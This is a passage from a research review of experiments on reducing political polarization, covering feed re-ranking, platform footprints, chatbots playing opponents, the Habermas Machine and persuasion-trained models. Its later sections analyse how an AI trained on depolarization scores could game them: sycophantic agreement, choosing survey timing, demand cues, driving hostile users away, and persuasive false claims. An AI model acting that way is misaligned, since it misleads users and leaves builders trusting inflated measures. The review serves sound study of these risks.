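Before these experiments, the best evidence suggested that feeds had little effect on polarization. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta tested several changes to the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. They ranked posts chronologically instead of by algorithm, limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and removed political ads. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

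In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on X without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching feeds in either direction did not significantly change an index of partisanship and affective polarization.

However, political opinions did change. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on policy priorities and current events, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off did not produce a comparable shift to the left. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological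 feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from those using the algorithm in ways the researchers couldn't measure. A platform that monitored only affective polarization would have concluded that its algorithm had no political effect.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper by Stray's team, suggests that its results differ from those of the Meta studies because Meta's researchers tested the wrong algorithms. A chronological feed orders posts without regard to how hostile they are, and a post from the other side may be an insult. Piccardi and colleagues make much the same argument. It is plausible, and the 91 percent cut in hostile posts was far more targeted than any change in the Meta studies. But the experiments also differed in their platforms, years and participants, and nobody has compared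 a chronological feed with a re-ranked one in the same study.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Judging from the reported p-value, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of turning on X's algorithm is roughly −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations. That rules out a large effect on polarization but not one of 0.027, the size Stray and colleagues found. The comparison is only approximate because the two indexes contain different questions, but an effect this small could easily be detected in one experiment and missed in another.

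All of these experiments took place in the United States, most of them near an election. Nobody knows whether the same rankings would reduce hostility in a country with many parties, or in one where ethnic or religious divisions matter more than partisan ones.

### Does a small effect matter if it lasts?

Stray and colleagues concede that an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is small. They argue that it matters because a platform can apply an algorithm to everyone and leave it running, whereas one-off treatments reduce hostility by 5.4 points on average but soon wear off.

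A rough calculation supports them. Multiply each treatment's effect by the number of weeks it lasts. If a one-off treatment loses 75 percent of its remaining effect each week, as in the first week of follow-up studies, its total is

5.4 / ln 4 ≈ 3.9 point-weeks

A steady 1.5-point effect would exceed that total in less than three weeks and add up to 39 point-weeks after six months. Re-ranking feeds would also reach people who would never volunteer for a conversation with an opponent.

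The experiment did not establish whether the effect was steady. Nor did it establish that the effects of an algorithmic change are "permanent, and potentially compounding", as the project's announcement says. Stray and colleagues combined the pre-election and January surveys into one estimate, so we can't tell whether the effect grew, held or shrank between them. About 60 percent of the combined answers came from the pre-election survey, when three of the five algorithms had been running for about a month on X and Reddit and for only one to two weeks on Facebook. The researchers cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. That is a reason to expect the January answers to reflect a settled state, but a separate estimate for January would be much better evidence.

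No one surveyed the participants after the extension was removed. The effect could have disappeared within days of the old feed returning, as effects do after most short treatments. This may not matter for a platform that never restores the old feed, but it matters for choosing a measure, because an attitude that depends on a constant supply of gentler posts may not survive an election campaign, a move to another app or a new owner with different priorities.

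There is even less evidence that the effect compounds over time. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a week of treatment made people two degrees warmer toward opponents, and months of treatment in the larger experiment had no greater effect. The treatments were different, so this doesn't rule out accumulation, but strong compounding should have produced a bigger effect in the longer experiment.

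There are better reasons to think a platform could achieve more than the researchers did. Participants averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. Stray and colleagues also point out that less polarized users share less polarizing posts, which would spread the effect to others.

Their last argument is that journalists, politicians and other creators would write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it. Both experiments measured the scores' effects before writers had any reason to adapt, because the people who wrote the posts didn't know that a classifier was rewarding compassion or penalizing outrage. If a whole platform used the same score, some writers would become more constructive and others would learn to make an attack sound compassionate.

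### Build Up's polarization footprint

Build Up, a peacebuilding organization, compares entire platforms by measuring the content of their feeds. *The Kenya Polarization Footprint* (2025) covers five platforms and a sample of 5,000 Kenyans, chosen to match the country's population. An app collected the first 100 posts in each participant's feed and the comments on them. Build Up used these to calculate three scores for each platform, ranked the platforms on each score, and added up the ranks.

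| Platform | Posts and comments that attack or stereotype a group | Threads with such content where nobody objects | Separation between users' feeds | Overall rank (1 is least polarizing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.52% | 75% | 26.9 | 1 |
| Instagram | 0.36% | 78% | 31.6 | 2 |
| TikTok | 0.53% | 74% | 35.0 | 3 |
| YouTube | 0.62% | 66% | 48.9 | 4 |
| X | 3.83% | 83% | 62.5 | 5 |

The separation score measures how well the accounts in a person's feed predict which other accounts appear there. It is high when users see distinct groups of sources.

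X comes last on all three measures, by a wide margin on the first. The order of the others is less meaningful. Facebook ranks ahead of TikTok on hostile content by only 0.01 percentage points, but the margin of error for each is dozens of times larger. Adding ranks treats that difference the same as the sixfold one between YouTube and X, because both are one rank apart. A platform can also move up the table without changing anything if a competitor gets worse.

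The footprint describes only posts, so Build Up also asked participants how they felt about their own and other parties, ethnic groups and religions. The answers did not always match the footprint. Users of X reported more polarization than users of most other platforms, as expected from its footprint, but so did users of Facebook, which had the best footprint. Build Up says it can't yet explain this. More hostile people may prefer Facebook for unrelated reasons, or users may encounter hostility there outside the main feed, in group chats or direct messages, which the app did not collect.

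Build Up's *Polarization Footprint Method* (2025) also explains that the annotators read only text, so for YouTube and TikTok they read titles, descriptions and comments but did not assess the videos. Partly for this reason, Build Up presents its figures as minimums. Minimums are sensible for showing that a problem exists but less suitable for ranking platforms, because the amount left uncounted probably differs between video and text platforms.

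These flaws would matter more if the footprint became a target, and Tech and Social Cohesion's *How Polarizing Is Your Feed?* proposes using it to label, tax or regulate platforms. Build Up counts a call to lower the tone as a challenge to hostility, so a platform could improve its score on unchallenged hostility by automatically posting a request for calm under every offensive comment.

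## What happens when chatbots are used to reduce hostility?

After talking for five or ten minutes with a chatbot that plays a supporter of the other party, Americans tend to rate that party about 4 to 12 points warmer on a feeling thermometer. Nearly all of the gain disappears within weeks. The chatbots in these experiments followed written instructions that the researchers fixed in advance, and nobody trained them to raise the thermometer score. Other researchers have used people's responses to train language models to win agreement or change opinions, but did not measure hostility.

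### Conversations with a simulated opponent

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* describes five experiments with a total of 3,960 American partisans. The first tested how much people wanted to avoid an opponent. The researchers had 608 participants choose repeatedly between chatting about immigration for three minutes and writing about their own death for varying lengths of time. On average, people found the chat as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of writing about death when the partner was a live opponent, and 5.06 minutes when it was a chatbot. The researchers conclude that a chatbot halves the aversion, but the medians were 3.38 and 3.00 minutes. The type of partner therefore mattered little to a typical participant, and a minority who badly wanted to avoid a human produced most of the difference in the averages.

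The second experiment, which found the 4.3-point rise in warmth described earlier, had no control group. Slightly fewer than half of its participants became any warmer.

The third study did have control groups. The researchers randomly assigned 679 Democrats to spend ten minutes discussing environmental policy with a Republican chatbot, arguing with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better, or playing the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards, the three groups rated Republicans at 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 degrees. The 12-degree difference can't come from the pleasure of chatting or from answering the same question twice. However, nobody rated Republicans beforehand, and the groups were uneven (198, 244 and 237 people) after the researchers excluded participants for things like switching browser tabs. If hostile people were more likely to be excluded from the Republican chatbot group, their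 absence explains some of the difference.

In the fourth experiment, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked for five minutes with either an opponent chatbot (about immigration) or the pet chatbot. They then chose whether to spend three minutes talking with a real opponent or writing about death, and had to do what they chose. In the opponent chatbot group, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent in the pet group. The odds of choosing it were 1.33 times as high in the opponent chatbot group (95 percent interval 1.04 to 1.71).

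This is better evidence than a stated intention, but the comparison may make the opponent chatbot look more effective than it was. The pet chatbot's prompt described the chat as "an exercise in disagreement and debate" and instructed it to look for points of argument, which may have left some people in that group tired of arguing with strangers. A group that played Space Invaders would have shown whether this happened, but the fourth experiment didn't include one.

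The fifth experiment tested whether the effect lasted. Right after five minutes with a Republican chatbot, Democrats in a sample of 1,104 were 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than the pet group was (*d* = 0.46). A week later, 924 of them answered again, and the difference was 1.03 points (*d* = 0.05), with an interval from −0.41 to 2.47. So between none and a quarter of the effect remained, which is similar to the results of studies without AI.

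The researchers see signs of a small lasting effect. Averages summarize the ratings poorly because many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero. An analysis of ranks suggested that about a fifth of the effect had survived. Pooling this follow-up with one from the third experiment gave a *d* of 0.12 overall and 0.26 among the more extreme half of participants. But the researchers had not planned the pooled analysis, and their planned test of whether extreme partisans kept more of the effect was not significant.

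They also argue that the chatbots worked more by giving people information than by being friendly. A language model scored every conversation from 1 to 5 for how far the chatbot's statements contradicted stereotypes, and the opponent chatbots averaged 2.83, compared with 1.33 for the pet chatbots. This is weak support, because the scoring rules gave a 1 to any chatbot that didn't represent a social group, so the pet chatbots were almost bound to score low.

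The second and third experiments used a short prompt telling the chatbot to answer as an ordinary supporter of the party. The researchers rewrote the prompt for the fourth and fifth, partly to stop the chatbot from passing as human. They now told it to be warm, joke at its own expense, treat the other side's views fairly and admit where its own side is wrong. Few real partisans do all of this, so the results on behavior and durability come from conversations with an unusually likable opponent.

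### When the chatbot is more extreme than the voters

In the second experiment, participants also guessed how a typical opponent would answer six questions about green consumer habits, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers gave the chatbots the same questions and calculated each chatbot's average answer from the probabilities it assigned to the five options. Both chatbots' answers were more extreme than those of the voters they represented.

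| | Democrats judging Republicans | Republicans judging Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' real average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Average guess before the chat | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Chatbot's own position | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Typical person's error before | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Typical person's error after | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| Chatbot's error | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Accuracy still improved, because most people started out further from the truth than the chatbot was. Democrats gained much more than Republicans because they had been much more wrong.

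A chatbot can therefore improve its users' accuracy scores without being accurate, as long as the users were further from the truth than it was. A Democrat who came to believe exactly what the Republican chatbot's answers implied would still underestimate real Republicans by 0.64 points. A Republican who already knew that Democrats average 4.15 and adopted the Democratic chatbot's position would end up 0.43 points further from the truth. The same chatbot would score well among badly informed users and poorly among well-informed ones, and its score could fall as its users learned. Developers should compare the chatbot with real voters before they judge it by how much its users improve.

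The Republican and Democratic chatbots gave extreme answers to the survey questions, but those answers may not reflect what users hear, since only 1.5 percent of the chatbots' messages in conversation reinforced a stereotype. It is also easy to teach users accurate answers to six questions without teaching them anything else. Among Democrats, conversations that came closer to the wording of the six questions improved accuracy more (a correlation of 0.19) but did not noticeably increase warmth (0.04). Among Republicans, gains in accuracy and warmth were unrelated, so something other than better information must have made them warmer.

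### An ally who disagrees and an opponent who agrees

People from the other party usually disagree with us, so it is hard to tell whether we react to their party or to their opinions. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* separated the two. In September 2025, 1,983 Americans picked a political issue and wrote down their position. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other party and agreed or disagreed with their position. The conversation lasted up to four exchanges.

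The table shows effects in thermometer points relative to a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them. Entries with an asterisk follow from the other two figures in the row.

| Chatbot | In-party warmth | Out-party warmth | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −2.3 | +0.8* | −3.1 |
| Other party, agreed | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Other party, disagreed | −0.7* | +2.3 | −3.0 |

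The disagreeing ally and disagreeing opponent chatbots were equally effective at narrowing the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party, which is the usual measure. But nearly three-quarters of the ally's effect came from people feeling less warmth toward their own party. The researchers are cautious about the opponent's effect because it vanished among participants who had correctly understood the chatbot's position.

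These figures may overstate the conversations' effect compared with no conversation. The baseline was a chat with an agreeable ally, which could itself make people more partisan.

The chatbot opponent that agreed with participants also made the parties seem closer together. On a 100-point scale, the perceived gap between Democrats and Republicans on the participant's issue shrank by 9.6 points, although participants' own opinions did not move. Nobody could check whether this made their perceptions more accurate, because participants wrote their own statements and no survey had asked other Democrats and Republicans about them. The researchers had assigned the chatbot to agree, regardless of what real opponents think. If few real opponents would agree, the score improved because the conversation gave participants a false impression.

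At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered a follow-up that the researchers presented as an unrelated study. None of the effects on warmth remained. The only lasting effect was that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally thought their own party was further from their position (by 3.9 points, down from 5.4).

People were most satisfied with the ally chatbot that agreed with them. Satisfaction with the other three chatbots was 0.28 to 0.80 points lower on a five-point scale, with the smallest drop for the opponent that agreed. Training a chatbot on user ratings would therefore push it toward the version that did least to reduce polarization.

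### Which side the participant argues

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of arguing with a chatbot. The 527 American participants argued for or against their real view on an issue such as postal voting. Of these, 469 argued with a GPT-5.1 chatbot that took the opposite position, in either a combative debate or a cooperative discussion, and some could earn a small bonus. The other 58 wrote an essay. The researchers measured hostility as the difference between participants' ratings of people on their own side of the issue and people on the other side.

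| | Argued own view | Argued the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the opponents' case | The chatbot | The participant |
| Extra fall in hostility compared with an essay | *d* = 0.33 (*p* = 0.058) | *d* = 0.08 (not significant) |
| Empathy right afterwards compared with an essay | 0.74 higher | 0.53 lower |

Hostility fell more among people who argued their own view with the chatbot than among those who argued against it (*d* = 0.21). Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because playing devil's advocate has worked better in classroom debates. It probably worked less well here because a devil's advocate faces a fluent chatbot defending what they already believe, which gives them little reason to reconsider. A cooperative discussion reduced hostility more than a debate for the devil's advocates but made no significant difference for the others. The bonus did not reduce hostility.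 These results may not apply to devil's advocacy between people, as in the Ideological Turing Test experiment, where the partner was another student.

In the version that reduced hostility most, participants argued their own view with the chatbot. They ended up with weaker support for democratic norms than people who wrote an essay for their own view (*d* = 0.35). This result calls for caution because the essay group was tiny and 44 percent of participants started at the maximum score, so their scores could not rise.

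Two weeks later, 350 people returned for a second session, and hostility had risen again among those who had argued their own view. The second session covered a new issue, so the ratings were of different opponents. The devil's advocates had become slightly better at taking other people's perspectives in general (*d* = 0.17), which Zhu and colleagues suggest may be a delayed benefit. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and only ten people remained in the comparison group.

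### The Habermas Machine and predicted endorsement

The Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements, learned from people's responses. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how they trained it on data from 2,473 people in the United Kingdom. Participants ranked draft statements, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. They then trained the reward model to give each draft a score *r* for each person, so that

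probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If one statement scores one point higher than another, the person should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. The model that writes the drafts learned from statements that participants had rated highly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that when researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement, so selecting for the score did more than good drafting.

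To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and promised a bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. The machine's 56 percent preference rate comes from this comparison. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would do against an experienced mediator.

Tessler and colleagues also measured things the machine had not optimized. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The researchers measured how far members' own opinions converged by comparing the sizes of the two camps. If four people in a group of five agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the group's agreement score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. This score rose by about 8 points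 on average in groups that used the machine, and didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

A rise in agreement can mean that people found a compromise or that the minority gave in. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. Yet the revised statements gave minority views a weight of 36 percent, although minorities made up only 29 percent of members on average. Checking the statements for fairness would therefore not have shown which way the members were moving.

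Policy opinions also shifted in a common direction across groups. In a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused such shifts. Still, a developer who wants to reduce hostility between people without steering their policy opinions would have to watch for them.

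Nobody measured whether members felt warmer toward those who disagreed. Members wrote privately to the machine and never spoke to each other, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the chance to build relationships. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly replies that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes a more political objection from Oleart and Palomo Hernández, that treating deliberation as a technical problem takes the politics out of it and bypasses the bodies that normally stand between citizens and government. Predicting endorsement more accurately would not answer either objection, because both concern things that an endorsement score does not measure.

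### Training models to persuade

The closest precedent for a chatbot trained on a polarization score comes from research on persuasion. In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to language models about political issues and rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

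The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. It also lowered the share of accurate factual claims by 2.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a second method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, while persuasion did not significantly change. The loss of accuracy therefore came with selecting replies for their predicted effect, not with all training on persuasive material.

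The models seem to have become less accurate because they made more claims. Across the experiments, conversations packed with facts and figures were the most persuasive, ahead of those that used deep canvassing, a technique built on listening and sharing stories. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16 percent. Falsehood itself did not appear to help, since telling a model to make things up made it less accurate but no more persuasive. If someone checks the claims, a developer might therefore be able to penalize false ones without losing much of the persuasive effect.

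The reward did not include accuracy, so accuracy served as a held-out measure and showed a downside that the persuasion score could not. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the claims, and its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84.

The change in opinions also lasted longer than the change in warmth in the synthetic-contact experiment. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. That follow-up came before the persuasion training, so it is unknown whether the extra persuasion from the reward model lasts as long.

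### What experiments with fixed prompts leave unknown

The experiments fall on two sides of a gap.

| System | What it optimized | What researchers measured separately | Hostility measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated opponents and debate partners | Nothing (fixed prompt) | Warmth, beliefs about opponents, and in one case a real choice | Yes |
| Habermas Machine | Predicted endorsement of a statement | Members' opinions, outside ratings of the statements | No |
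| Persuasion-trained chatbots | Predicted change of opinion | Accuracy of claims | No |

In the partisan-expectations study, an opponent who agreed with the participant raised warmth almost twice as much as one who disagreed. Training a chatbot on thermometer ratings would reinforce whatever raises them, so the chatbot could first learn to play an opponent who shares whatever view the user has just expressed, which is a form of sycophancy. It would misrepresent the other party, and people might be disappointed when they met a real member of it.

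*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to rewarding changes in belief without specifying how they should come about. Rewarding changes in a thermometer score also leaves this unspecified.

It is also unknown whether the other benefits would survive training. In the synthetic-contact studies, warmth, accuracy and willingness to meet an opponent all improved, but the chatbots were not trained to increase one at the expense of the others. Testing whether these outcomes still improve together would require an experiment that trains a chatbot on one and measures the rest.

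Such an experiment would need a lot of data. The synthetic-contact studies contain 1,222 conversations with an opponent chatbot that ended in a thermometer rating, about 2 percent of the number that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. Developers may use simulated people instead. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader this way, rewarding it for changes in a simulated listener's beliefs during the conversation. The trained model also succeeded with listener models that were not used in training. Simulated partisans would be cheap and could answer indefinitely, but a chatbot trained on them would learn what makes a language model report warmer feelings. Its tactics would still have to be tested on people.

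It is also unclear how much users' suspicion would matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the conversation 28 percent less persuasive, and people argued back more. The experiment didn't measure hostility. Zhu and colleagues told participants that they were helping to collect data for training AI, and revealed the real purpose only at the end. But if a company openly trained its chatbot to make people like the other party, some users would probably see the training itself as political bias.

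## Which scores could an AI improve without changing attitudes or behavior?

An AI system could improve any of the common depolarization scores without making people treat their opponents better, though some scores are much harder to inflate than others. Nobody has trained a chatbot or a feed on such a score with real users and studied what it learned, so the evidence comes from experiments in which a score changed for the wrong reason, usually because of something a system could easily learn to do.

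### The thermometer gap

Criticizing the user's own party is probably the easiest way for an AI to narrow the gap between in-party and out-party ratings. A chatbot ally that disagreed with users narrowed it mostly by lowering their ratings of their own party, and a similar drop may explain about half of the effect of re-ranking feeds. The change in feeling is real, but ratings of the other party barely rise, which is clear when the two ratings are viewed separately.

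Using only the out-party rating avoids this problem, but that rating depends on whom people picture. Just before the survey question, a feed could raise the rating by showing a few posts from out-party moderates who rarely talk politics. Nobody has tested this. Some of the increase would correct a misperception, since typical opponents are milder than people imagine, but a system rewarded for higher ratings will select the mildest examples it can find.

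The timing of the survey matters even more. Most of the warmth people gained from talking to a simulated opponent disappeared within a week, so a system that chooses when to survey its users would learn to do it in the first few minutes after the conversation.

### Giving the answer that seems wanted

A chatbot can also reveal to users which rating it is meant to produce. A demand effect is the bias that arises when participants guess what a researcher wants and answer accordingly. It seems to be rarer in online surveys than critics assume. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people picked a news article to read, and some learned beforehand that the researchers expected them to choose an outlet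 friendly to their party. None of these announcements moved the results toward the stated expectation.

Paying participants worked slightly better. Mummolo and Peterson offered some of them a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about attacking a foreign country and by about 5 points in one about welfare, though the second increase was only borderline significant. Among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus made no detectable difference.

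*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays researcher Gaurav Sood's less comforting interpretation that participants don't respond to the hypothesis because they barely read it. Mummolo and Peterson's data partly support him. Without any hint, about a third of participants could pick the right hypothesis from a short list. In the first survey, stating it outright raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points.

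If inattention protects surveys from demand effects, a chatbot could remove that protection, because it holds people's attention for several minutes and can repeat itself. Mummolo and Peterson also point out that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person. An online questionnaire can't give such cues, but a chatbot can, and training would select whichever ones raised the ratings. Their result is therefore reassuring about a feed followed by a separate survey, but much less so about a chatbot that asks for the rating itself.

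Small effects are also more vulnerable than large ones. Mummolo and Peterson checked whether people who had guessed the purpose of one experiment behaved differently in the next. The effect among these people was 6 percentage points larger, which was not statistically significant. They made up about 38 percent of the sample, so if demand caused the whole difference, it would add

0.38 × 6 ≈ 2.3 percentage points

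to the average effect. That hardly matters for an effect of 20 points. When Mummolo and Peterson subtracted 3 points from each of 40 published effects, only two lost their statistical significance. But they make an exception for studies of very small effects, and 2.3 points is more than the 1.5 degrees by which re-ranked feeds narrowed the thermometer gap. The feed experiments have a separate defense, since most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants noticed nothing unusual. Chatbot experiments don't, and what remains of their effects after a week is about as small.

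Asking the same question before and after a conversation could make the purpose more obvious. Many researchers now do this because it gives more precise results, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cautions that the evidence for its safety comes from just six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose creating demand on purpose to see how far it can move the results. If openly asking for a warm rating raises ratings by two points, an unspoken hint is unlikely to explain a gain of five. A later review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson's *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. However, this relies on a designer who wants to avoid demand effects, and a system trained on the ratings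 would benefit from them.

### Answers that people don't quite mean

If a system gets partisans to stop giving survey answers just to support their side, its score improves even though their attitudes haven't changed. Mummolo and Peterson cite a 2015 study by Bullock and colleagues in which small bonuses for correct answers halved the gap between the factual beliefs that Democrats and Republicans reported.

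Changing the question can have a similar effect. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed people small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. Some versions mentioned President Obama and others the Republican Congress. On a 100-point scale, people rated the same figures 5.2 to 9.5 points lower when the question mentioned the opposing party. Everyone saw the figures, so ignorance of them can't explain the difference. A platform could shrink this kind of partisan gap by leaving the party out of the question.

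Whether this works on feelings is less clear. A thermometer question has to name the party being rated, and researchers can't pay people for a correct answer. But if users came to think it was rude to give a zero, ratings would rise even if they liked their opponents no better.

### Beliefs about opponents

A chatbot can raise its users' accuracy by teaching them the answers to the survey, as happened to some extent with the six questions in the synthetic-contact research. Knowing those answers is good for users, but the score is misleading if a builder treats them as a sample of everything users believe about the other side. Questions on issues that never came up in the conversation would show how much else they had learned.

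Making opponents seem milder than they are is even easier. The agreeable chatbot opponent shrank the perceived gap between the parties regardless of what real opponents thought.

False claims can improve accuracy scores too. Suppose the average Republican's position on some issue is 6 on a ten-point scale, and a user who believes it is 9 moves halfway toward whatever a chatbot says. If the chatbot truthfully says 6, the user moves to 7.5. If it falsely says 3, the user moves to 6 and the chatbot gets a perfect score. Using the absolute error doesn't prevent this, because the user's final belief is correct. The builder would also have to check the chatbot's claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their persuasive chatbots.

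### Feeling understood

An AI can easily make people feel understood by agreeing with them, and language models already do this a lot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The study's 2025 preprint reports that sycophancy also increased people's trust in the model, which gives developers a reason to keep models sycophantic.

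A system that optimized for such trust would therefore have made people worse at settling their conflicts. These were personal conflicts, though, and trusting a chatbot is different from believing that the other political party understands you. We still need evidence on whether a chatbot that plays an opponent and agrees with the user would create that belief. The partisan-expectations experiment included an opponent who agreed, but nobody measured felt understanding. One test would be to ask real members of the other party to state the user's views. If they do so no more accurately than before, any rise in the user's felt understanding doesn't reflect better understanding by the other party.

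### Calmer words

Content scores are easy to inflate because a language model can turn an insult into a polite sentence with the same meaning. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* examined how tone changed after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 gave millions of people such a tool. It used 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. These cover the three months before and after the launch and the same months a year earlier, to allow for seasonal changes.

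The researchers estimated each comment's political slant from phrases that one party uses more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans. They measured hostility by how close a comment's words were in meaning to "hate", and toxicity with a classifier trained on human ratings. Comments became more extreme in opinion but slightly calmer in tone. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, or roughly 1 percent. Expressions of anger, fear, sadness and surprise hardly changed.

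Some results count against polishing as the explanation. Hostility fell more among frequent commenters, who showed little sign of using AI, and comments that the researchers classed as human also became calmer. The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments improved the forum's norms and that people adapted. If so, some of the improvement came from people really changing how they behaved online.

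However, the method for detecting AI text was poor. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being human, although nine of the twelve months came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers counted the 30 percent of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted, so they could easily have confused human comments with AI-assisted ones. The forum may also have calmed because the 2022 midterm elections had just ended, while the comparison year had no national election. We can't tell from these data whether people became more civil or only their text did.

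There is better evidence that content can improve while attitudes stay the same. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports one of the Meta experiments from 2020, in which researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization, changed detectably. A platform that judged itself by incivility would have counted this as a success. Piccardi and colleagues slightly warmed people's feelings by hiding hostile posts, so attitudes sometimes improve along with content scores. A builder has to survey people to know whether they have.

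### Statements nobody could object to

Rewarding a system for approval from both sides could teach it to write statements that commit nobody to anything. In the town arguing about parking, nearly every driver and cyclist would approve of "Our main street should work for everyone." A proposal to give up 20 of the 40 spaces would annoy some people on each side. A system that ranks statements by the lower of the two sides' ratings would therefore rank the vague statement above the proposal.

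The evidence so far mostly counts against the idea that an AI could raise its score by writing vague statements, since outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of non-professional mediators. But the machine chose from only 16 drafts at a time, and a search over thousands might turn up vague statements that score higher.

A simple check is to ask people what would happen if the town adopted the statement. If drivers expect to lose 5 spaces and cyclists expect to gain 30, the two sides have approved of different things.

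### Hostile users who leave

Any survey average improves when the most hostile people stop answering. Suppose 5 percent of a platform's users have a thermometer gap of 90 degrees and the rest average 40:

average gap = (0.05 × 90) + (0.95 × 40) = 42.5

If a new ranking drives away the hostile 5 percent of users, the average falls from 42.5 to 40 degrees. The platform could report a 2.5-degree improvement, more than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge achieved, even though nobody's feelings had changed.

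This happened in Sparr's simulation, but there is little sign of it in the field experiments. Stray and colleagues lost most of their participants before the last survey but found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. They could check this because they had a control group and a record of who had started, both of which a platform lacks if it just surveys whoever is still logging in.

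Even a small difference in dropout can matter when the effect is tiny. In Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), people paid to leave Facebook for six weeks were 0.03 standard deviations less polarized than the control group. The final survey reached 91 percent of the first group and 89 percent of the second. If the people who made up the extra two percentage points were more than one standard deviation less polarized than average, they could account for the whole difference. The researchers give reasons to think that dropout caused little bias, which they would not have to do if the effect were larger.

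### Users who stop caring about politics

People can also stay but lose interest in politics. Experiments that pay people to give up Facebook roughly test whether this lowers polarization, because giving it up also reduces political engagement.

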